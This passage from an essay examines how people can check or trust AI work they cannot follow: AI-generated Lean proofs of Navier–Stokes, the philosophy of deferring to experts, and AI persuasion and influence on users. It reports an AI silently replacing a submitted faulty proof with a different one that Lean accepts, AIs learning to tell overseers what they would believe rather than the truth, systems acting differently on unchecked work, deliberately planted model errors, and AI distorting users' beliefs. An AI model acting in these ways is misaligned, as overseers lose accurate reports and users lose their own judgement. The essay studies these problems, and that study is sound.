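So a person still has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and decide whether they mean what she intended. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) calls this an exercise of human judgement rather than clerical work. Checking the statement and definitions usually takes far less reading than the proof would, and she can test the statement on cases she understands. For instance, if she tried the faulty factoring theorem on 7, she would find that it held for a prime too and see that something was missing.

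People still have to decide whether a verified result was worth proving. A Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once and found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

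The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its official description of the problem allows an outside force. OpenAI's theorem leaves open whether a fluid can behave this way with no force on it, so someone has to read that description to know what the theorem settles. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Before awarding it, the institute would require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

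Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Lean code had compiled as expected and mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. But he and others found the 166-page paper very hard to learn from, because it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought the paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

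The Lean check couldn't show where the ideas came from either. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their work.

### A verified proof that didn't match the paper

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't match the 166 pages that many people assumed it had verified.

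In a simple example of the problem, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of their proof, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but the proof they submitted is still wrong. Developers who count any proof that Lean accepts as a success give an AI no incentive to preserve the original argument, and some incentive to replace it if it is faulty.

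One estimate in OpenAI's paper limits the size of a function's derivatives, which measure how quickly the function changes. The paper's version requires control over four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about this part of the paper, it found the difference in under four minutes. They still had to compare the two arguments by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. In a second case, the Lean code reaches a different bound from the paper's and uses a different method.

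These mismatches give little reason to doubt the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians will learn from the written version, and anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate in their own work can't rely on the Lean check to support it. The written proof therefore needs human referees as much as any other.

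Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. All ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company released in August, had Lean proofs. Only about 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts did, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*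 (2026) reported in late November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also undermined. OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but nobody could have read most of the others closely by then, so that figure is a minimum.

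Mathematicians have since given mixed verdicts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected to his field and thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors in the unverified majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

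First Proof, a test described in Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), provides better-controlled evidence that AI can do research mathematics. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online, and experts refereed the answers from four AI systems that used models available in May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The sample is small, but the organisers chose the problems in advance and reported the failures, so nobody could pick out the successes afterwards.

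At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had also solved part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other mathematicians can't check it yet.

### What proofs are for

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Many mathematicians were uneasy with a proof that no person could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in another proof assistant, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem but didn't give people a simple reason why four colours are enough.

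The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He judged success in mathematics by whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

Tao agrees with Thurston. He thinks a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a machine has verified it, and that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. A doctor who can't answer a patient's follow-up question fails a similar test of understanding.

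Tao also says that after a proof is found and verified, someone has to write it up clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and eventually the best version has to get into textbooks. AI speeds up finding and verifying the most, so he expects proofs to pile up at the later stages. He thinks AI will get better at writing up proofs, but he worries about papers that make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, he filled the margins of Jean Bourgain's papers with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through the papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

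*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and calls a proof that a machine has verified but people can't read "an intellectual dead end". That is too strong, because researchers who know that a theorem is true know which way to look and can build on it while someone searches for a clearer proof. The Lean code for Navier–Stokes was also detailed enough for Bastounis and colleagues to reconstruct parts of its argument, so people can recover at least some understanding from it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more moderate. It welcomes AI's help with proofs that people have failed to find, but rejects the idea that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics.

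The two sides disagree more about what journals should accept and whom they should credit than about what is valuable. For computer-assisted proofs, the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, requires that referees check the human part in the traditional way and that an interested reader be able to check that the code does essentially what its authors claim. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that, under this rule, people would have to referee all 166 pages of OpenAI's paper. The rule fits awkwardly because it assumes that people wrote an argument and left some calculations to a computer, whereas Lean can check an entire proof. But since Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper, the case for having people read the paper is strong.

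Mathematicians could also record a verified theorem without treating it as a finished paper. Tao lists a registry of formalised proofs among the field's new projects. Other mathematicians could use a registered theorem immediately, and a journal could reserve its credit for whoever explains it.

### Software and work without a formal statement

Engineers have also proved that some compilers and operating-system kernels meet formal specifications. If an AI supplied such a proof with its code, the programmer with 34,000 lines of unread code could read the specification instead. That could save her a great deal of reading, provided that the specification was much shorter than the code.

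But she would have to get the specification right. Suppose she asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. She can fix this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a shopping website, she would have to specify what customers should see when a payment fails halfway through, along with thousands of other details that nobody has written down. People often discover what they want from software only when they use it and dislike what it does.

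A proof about software also depends on assumptions about the software's environment, such as which version of a library the live system uses. If one of these assumptions is false, the program can fail even though the proof is correct.

Most work has no formal statement. Officials considering the forty-year pension plan could ask for a proof that contributions will cover payments, given certain birth rates and wages. They would still have to judge whether those figures were realistic and whether the plan was fair to today's children. A proof assistant can't check fairness until people agree on a definition, and they may never agree.

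Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the theorem identifies a situation where the equations stop describing the fluid. Physicists would have to use another method to find out what the fluid does in that situation.

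## When is it reasonable to defer to a system you cannot check?

Most physicists will never read the Lean code or the 166-page paper for the Navier–Stokes theorem. They will believe the theorem because other people have examined it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into them all.

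### Relying on someone else's reasons

Hardwig argues that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, even if she doesn't understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence, however long he studied. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig thinks this would be absurd, and concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself and that a patient shouldn't diagnose himself even after reading up on his symptoms.

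The chain of trust has to end somewhere. A patient may trust her family doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has read the trials. Hardwig thinks the patient can usually find out who has spent years studying the heart, even if she can't judge what they concluded. Evidence of training is much less useful for judging an AI system. It may have been trained on more medical text than any doctor could read, but this doesn't show that it learned to diagnose heart disease well.

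### Should an expert's judgement replace your own?

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarises a stronger view she defended in a book two years earlier. If someone is an authority for you on a question, their belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed with them. She calls this pre-emption. You are justified in treating someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

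*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) sets out the main argument for pre-emption, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, before criticising it. Suppose you weigh an expert's opinion against your own and sometimes side with yourself. You make mistakes at the expert's rate when you follow the expert and at your own higher rate when you don't, so you would do better to follow the expert every time. Zagzebski compares this to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about three-quarters of the time, and if they can't predict the individual flashes, they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

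Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. You would refuse because of what you already know about pills. But if the doctor's word has replaced your other reasons, you have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski replies that such an order can make you stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that comparing the order with what you know is weighing the evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

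Lackey also objects that a woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that her community is her best guide, and pre-emption would then make it rational for her to believe its teachings. She adds that someone who has ignored all other evidence for years has little to fall back on if she loses faith in her authority. In a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey discusses experts who prey on the people who trust them. If a doctor abuses a patient and calls it treatment, the patient's sense that something is wrong may be her only warning.

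In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version of pre-emption, in which an expert's judgement replaces only the reasons you have from within the expert's field. It doesn't replace them if you have reason to think that you know something relevant that the expert doesn't, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. You can still use other evidence against the expert, such as what the rest of the profession thinks.

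Grundmann accepts that this sometimes requires people to believe things that sound absurd. Suppose someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and held it at an even height all the way round. Most people guess that the gap between the rope and the ground would be close to zero, but it would be 12/2π, or about 1.9 metres. Someone who dismissed a mathematician's answer because it sounded ridiculous would be wrong.

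Lackey is right that following an expert every time isn't the best possible policy. She suggests following them except when you are certain they are wrong, but this does better only if you are usually right when you are certain. Suppose the doctor whose AI system misclassifies 10 of 100 skin lesions follows it except in four cases where she is certain it is wrong. There will be 8 errors in total if she is right about three of the four, but 12 if she is right about only one. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, confidence was a weak guide to who was right.

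Grundmann's conditions give the doctor a better basis for deciding whether to defer than how certain she feels. He assumes that the expert has already considered everything the layperson knows. A system given only a photograph of the lesion can't have taken into account that the patient burned himself there last week. If the doctor knows something like this, she has a good reason to depart from the system's answer. If she has only looked at the same photograph and formed a different impression, she should usually follow the system.

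Even when a doctor is right to follow the system, doing so may not be enough for her job. Lackey describes an oncologist who hears from a competent colleague, with no details, that a patient has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply announce it as an expert, because she couldn't answer questions about it. A doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis is in the same position. Lackey would treat all experts as advisers, who offer evidence and explain it. The philosopher Christoph Jäger, who criticised pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), also thinks an expert's main virtue is helping other people understand.

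### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree if she can't judge the question herself. He listed five things she could look at:

- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified people think of each expert, including formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record.

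All five are available for AI systems, but some are worth much less than they are for people.

A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how two experts argue. If one has a rebuttal to every point and the other never manages to reply, the first probably knows more. Debate between AI systems is meant to produce this kind of evidence. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Language models answer quickly and smoothly on almost every subject, so this sign is nearly useless for judging them.

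A system's explanation of its own answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanation may not describe how the system reached the answer. Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help a supervisor understand a decision from ones that merely get her to approve it, and notes that the two can be worded identically. It cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 study found the same effect with language models, but people did better when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency.

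Lumbroso proposes that an agent should record what would have changed each important decision. Suppose an agent reports that it kept the newer of two versions of a file because the older one relied on a feature that no longer exists. If the feature still existed, the agent should have kept the older one, and a programmer can look up whether it does. If the agent had said only that it kept the better version, the programmer would have nothing to look up. An agent can still invent a specific reason like this, but someone could catch it.

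Agreement among experts counts for less when they aren't independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. To see how much a second opinion adds, suppose that X makes a claim and Y agrees. The strength of their combined evidence is

[P(X claims it | true) / P(X claims it | false)] × [P(Y agrees | X claims it, true) / P(Y agrees | X claims it, false)].

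Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that X would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. X is then three times as likely to make the claim if it is true, so hearing it from X raises the probability to 75%. If Y is just as reliable and makes independent mistakes, its agreement raises the probability to 90%. If Y always copies X, it would agree whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 75%. Suppose instead that Y is another AI model trained on much of the same text, and that it agrees with X's true claims 95% of the time and X's false ones 80% of the time. Its agreement then raises the probability only to about 78%.

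This is a reason to give little weight to agreement among several copies of a model, and to be cautious about agreement among models from different companies. In tests by Shi and colleagues, another company's model usually corrected fewer of Claude's errors than ordinary people did.

An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is a good benchmark score or a favourable report from an outside evaluator. We can infer a lot from a person's credentials because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who has qualified as a doctor can almost certainly read a chart and notice that a patient has stopped breathing. AI systems' abilities are more uneven, so we can infer less from an exam result about what else they can do. Evaluators also can't vouch directly for work that is too advanced for them to judge.

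As evidence of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. AI companies have a similar interest in favourable results about their own systems. The systems may also be biased, even if they have no interests. For example, a model trained on users' approval may tend to agree with them. Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole field, because then consulting a second expert doesn't help to detect it. If most developers train their models in similar ways, users who consult a second model could face the same problem.

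Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer's predictions like this keep coming true, a novice can recognise her expertise without learning any astronomy. A track record is easier to establish for an AI system than for a person, since a developer can test the system on thousands of cases in an afternoon.

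*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* does not share Goldman's cautious optimism. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts instead.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

People took aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. This was reasonable because aspirin usually worked. Process reliabilism, a view in philosophy, similarly holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works.

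Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. They argued that scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation whose workings nobody can fully follow. They listed four grounds for that trust: tests of the program against its specification and against the world, checks that its results hold up when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures in similar work, and the judgement of experts who build and use such programs.

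Ferrario and colleagues, who include Durán, extend this to people working with AI. If a doctor and a system have often done better together than either alone, that history is evidence that their way of working is reliable. Ferrario and colleagues treat it as one sign of reliability alongside others, such as whether the team meets its profession's standards. Reliability comes in degrees, and it describes the way of working, not any single diagnosis. A patient can use it to decide whether to accept a diagnosis that neither she nor her doctor could fully explain.

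It seems reasonable to rely on a system with a good record even if we can't see how it works. Otherwise we would have to give up on human experts too, since nobody can trace how a radiologist's brain recognises a tumour. But a record of success is useful only to the extent that present cases resemble past ones. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether a team's advantage lasts when the AI is updated, the cases change, or the people change how they work. When a hospital installs a new version of a system, it partly replaces the process that produced the record.

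It can also be unclear which track record to use. Suppose a system reads 10,000 scans and gets 99% of them right. It is right on about 99.5% of the 9,900 scans that show common conditions, but only about half of the 100 that show a rare disease. A patient with the rare disease then has about a 50% chance of a correct reading, despite the system's 99% overall accuracy. The hospital could discover this by measuring accuracy separately for each disease, but only if someone eventually found out which patients had the rare one.

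### From work people can check to work they can't

Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers from a system and find that all are correct. If the system's error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. After 10,000 checks without an error, the limit would be about 0.03%.

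These limits apply only to the kind of work that people sampled. Suppose people can check four-fifths of a system's work, and the 1,000 correct answers all came from that part. The error rate over all its work could then be anywhere from near zero to slightly above 20%, because the remaining fifth could be entirely wrong. Checking another million answers from the first part wouldn't change this. Setting a lower limit on errors in the remaining fifth requires an assumption, such as that the system makes errors at most ten times as often on work that people can't check. That would limit the error rate there to about 3%, but nobody can measure whether ten is the right number.

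A check that relies on how the task is built doesn't have this problem. When the organiser in Zhang and colleagues' example checks a random requirement of her conference schedule, her chance of finding a conflict depends on the schedule itself, so the system's record on earlier schedules doesn't matter. Most difficult work can't be checked this way.

People trust human experts beyond what anyone has checked. If an engineer's bridges have stood for thirty years, people tend to trust her to design an unusual tunnel. This is reasonable partly because the same physics applies to bridges and tunnels, and partly because we know a lot about how human skill carries over from one job to another. We know less about how AI systems' skill carries over. Developers have trained them hardest on tasks that software can mark, so they may perform better on those tasks than on others. A system that could recognise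 which work people check might also behave differently on the rest.

A good record on one task can mislead people about another. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were good at engineering, where failure is usually obvious. Someone who had seen only that work might have trusted the agents to decide what their experiments proved. The agents were bad at this, which people discovered because experts were still good enough to grade the papers.

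### Evidence on easy and hard tasks

Researchers can study how well AI trained on easy tasks handles hard ones by using questions whose answers they know and hiding some of the answers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the often wrong labels of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method produced a model that performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far better than the weak model. They had less success predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

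Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. A 2025 study by Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues was less encouraging. They used results from thousands of models to sort the questions in six datasets by difficulty, and found that training on either easy or hard questions didn't consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty.

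These experiments show that a model can sometimes do better than the people or models that supervised it, which is encouraging for the use of AI on hard problems. They are weaker evidence that a particular answer deserves trust, because they measure whether training on easy questions improves performance on hard ones, while a user wants to know whether correct answers to easy questions predict correct answers to hard ones. The researchers also had an answer key for every question, so somebody could answer even the hardest ones. It would be useful to repeat the experiments with current models on unsolved problems and score the models' answers as solutions arrive.

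Some work that people can't check today will become checkable, as with Goldman's eclipse. Officials considering the forty-year pension plan could ask the system to predict next year's births and wages, then compare the predictions with the results. Errors would give them reason to doubt the system, but even if the predictions are right, the officials still won't know how the plan will work out in its thirtieth year.

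### Does a system report what it knows?

When an expert advises patients, they rely on her to say what she really thinks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes why it is hard to ensure that an AI system does the same.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of events. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the screen. The system may therefore contain the information that the diamond is gone, but a guard who watches the video sees nothing wrong.

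The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To train it to answer, they show people many videos, ask them whether the diamond is safe, and reward the AI for matching their answers. The AI might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or to report what a person watching the video would believe. Suppose people judge 990 of 1,000 training cases correctly and a trick fools them in the other 10.

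| | Matches people's answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what happened | 990 | 1,000 |
| Reports what a person would believe | 1,000 | 990 |

Training on people's answers favours the second kind of report. If the owners found and removed the 10 bad cases, the two kinds would score the same, so training would still not favour the honest one. Lumbroso similarly writes that an agent that works for approval "has learned the supervisor, not the task". Such an agent could build up an excellent record on everything its supervisor can judge.

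Some later researchers have tried to read the information from inside the model instead of asking for it. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves as truth should. If p⁺ is the probability that the pattern assigns to a statement and p⁻ the probability it assigns to the statement's negation, the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. They searched for a pattern that made

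(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible over many pairs of statements. This required no human judgements about which statements were true. Across six models, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

But a consistent person's beliefs also follow this rule, even when they are wrong. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many patterns unrelated to truth can satisfy the formula. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer.

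Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues had more success in a study that first appeared in 2023. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. They then trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity for questions without Bob and tested it on questions with Bob. On a standard measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones, the best detector recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was trained on.

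Researchers can sometimes read the right answer from a model's internal activity even when its output is wrong. However, Mallen and colleagues deliberately built the mistakes into their models, which were older and smaller than today's, and they knew every right answer. Suppose one detector reports the truth and another reports what the best human experts would conclude. The two will agree on every question the experts can answer correctly. Choosing between them on questions the experts can't answer means relying on a track record from easier ones, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve.

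### Moral questions

Establishing that a system is an expert on ethics would be even harder. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we normally identify experts by using some independent check on who is getting things right, and that we have no such check for morality. We can test a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe by watching the sky, but no future event will settle who was right about abortion. Likewise, the officials can't look up how often the system has been right about fairness before accepting its claim that the pension plan is fair to today's children.

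Agreement among a system's users is also little help in deciding whether to defer to it. If officials in thirty countries all ask the same model whether their plans are fair, their shared conclusion counts as one opinion, as it would if they were followers repeating what a guru told them. By the time someone objects, the officials may also have stopped making the arguments that would have exposed a mistake.

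Still, it is sometimes wise to take someone's word on a moral matter. Lackey describes a person who knows he is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, his bias may distort the weighing. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, thinks this is why moral advice is so useful. More reflection can give people more chances to talk themselves into what suits them. A manager might similarly ask an AI system whether she has judged two job applicants by different standards. She has good reason to doubt herself on that question, and she can check the system's answer against the applications.

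Goldman distinguishes primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from secondary questions, such as which considerations bear on the primary question and what the best arguments on each side are. People who disagree about abortion can often agree on the answers to the secondary questions. An AI system could be an expert on the secondary questions about the pension plan. It could calculate how much each generation would pay, list the principles of fairness that people have proposed, and show which of them the plan violates. Officials could check much of this and use it without accepting the system's verdict on whether the plan is fair.

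They would also have to defend the plan. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who does the right thing only because another person told her to lacks moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why it is right. Suppose the plan makes a 63-year-old bricklayer work two years longer than he expected, and he asks an official why that is fair to him. She can read out the system's reasons, but if he replies that bricklayers die younger than civil servants, she will need to know whether that changes the answer.

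## Can people still set the aims and answer for the results?

Many people who expect AI to outperform human experts propose that people set the goals and let AI work out how to reach them. An official who can't follow the reasoning behind a pension plan, for example, might still decide what the plan is for.

### People already direct experts they can't follow

Suppose a singer has a tumour in her throat. Her doctor says that surgery would give her a 90% chance of being alive in five years but end her career, while radiotherapy would give her an 80% chance and probably save her voice. She can't evaluate the trials behind these numbers, but she knows how much singing matters to her. Two patients given the same odds might reasonably choose differently. Similarly, clients tell their lawyers whether to settle, and ministers who couldn't design a submarine decide how much to spend on defence.

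The best argument for the proposal is that people could keep contributing in this way however large the capability gap became. A system with complete knowledge of cancer would still need to find out what the singer wanted. It might learn to predict her choice, but if the hospital acted on the prediction without asking her, she would lose authority over her treatment.

However, the singer depends on the doctor for the two percentages. If her real chance with radiotherapy were 50%, she might choose surgery. She also can't choose a treatment that nobody mentions. Patients can accept this dependence partly because a second doctor may disagree with the first, a medical board can take away a licence, and a court can award damages.

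### A council chooses a transport plan

Suppose a city council has $500 million to spend on transport and asks an AI system which plan would benefit residents most. The system considers thousands of designs and presents two that would each use the whole budget. A ring road would produce benefits worth $60 million a year for the next 20 years. A tram network would take ten years to build and then produce benefits worth $60 million a year for 30 years.

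To compare them, the system has to decide how much less a benefit counts if it arrives later. Economists usually value a benefit B that arrives in t years at B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Ring road: total benefit | Tram: total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $981 million | $1,102 million |
| 5% | $748 million | $566 million |

The tram is better at a discount rate of 2%, and the road is better at 5%. The right rate depends partly on what else the city could do with the money and partly on how much today's residents should give up for future ones. If the system chooses the rate, it makes part of the ethical decision that the councillors thought they had kept for themselves.

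A councillor who knows about discount rates can ask for both rows of the table and check them with a spreadsheet. The $60 million is harder to check because it comes from a traffic model that nobody on the council understands. The table also doesn't show that the system dropped a cheaper plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre, perhaps because other councils had rejected such charges.

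Human consultants also decide which options to show their clients, and they have biases too. But a council can hire a second firm, and its own engineers can often tell where the first firm cut corners. These checks weaken if both firms and the engineers rely on the same few AI models, which may all leave out the same option.

The councillors' goals may also change once they see the plans. If they ask only for shorter journeys, the system might propose a charge so high that poorer residents stop driving. The councillors might then realise that they care about who benefits, even if they had never thought about it before. So they need to stay involved after setting the goals, and to understand the plans well enough to notice what they forgot to ask for.

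### When users ask AI what to value

A councillor who finds the discount rate confusing might ask the system which rate is fair. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study how often they put people's own judgement at risk.

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgements by pressuring her to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort her actions by drafting a public comment that doesn't reflect her views.

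A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or later does. A conversation had severe potential to distort value judgements if, for example, the user told Claude that she trusted only Claude for ethical guidance.

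About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software. People who got moral verdicts from Claude had usually asked for them and rarely disagreed with them.

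The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in about one conversation in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 5,600. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me."

The study found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there weren't any. The method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user whose values had shifted might think she had come to see the matter more clearly.

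The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates also don't show how many people were affected, since one person may have had many of these conversations.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect the problem. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people submitting feedback may have changed.

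### AI that tries to persuade

In that study, nobody had told the AI to change the user's mind. A company that wanted the road contract might tell its system to do that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people when that is its goal, comparing several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people.

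In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then gave a new rating. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far their opinions moved, compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
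|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

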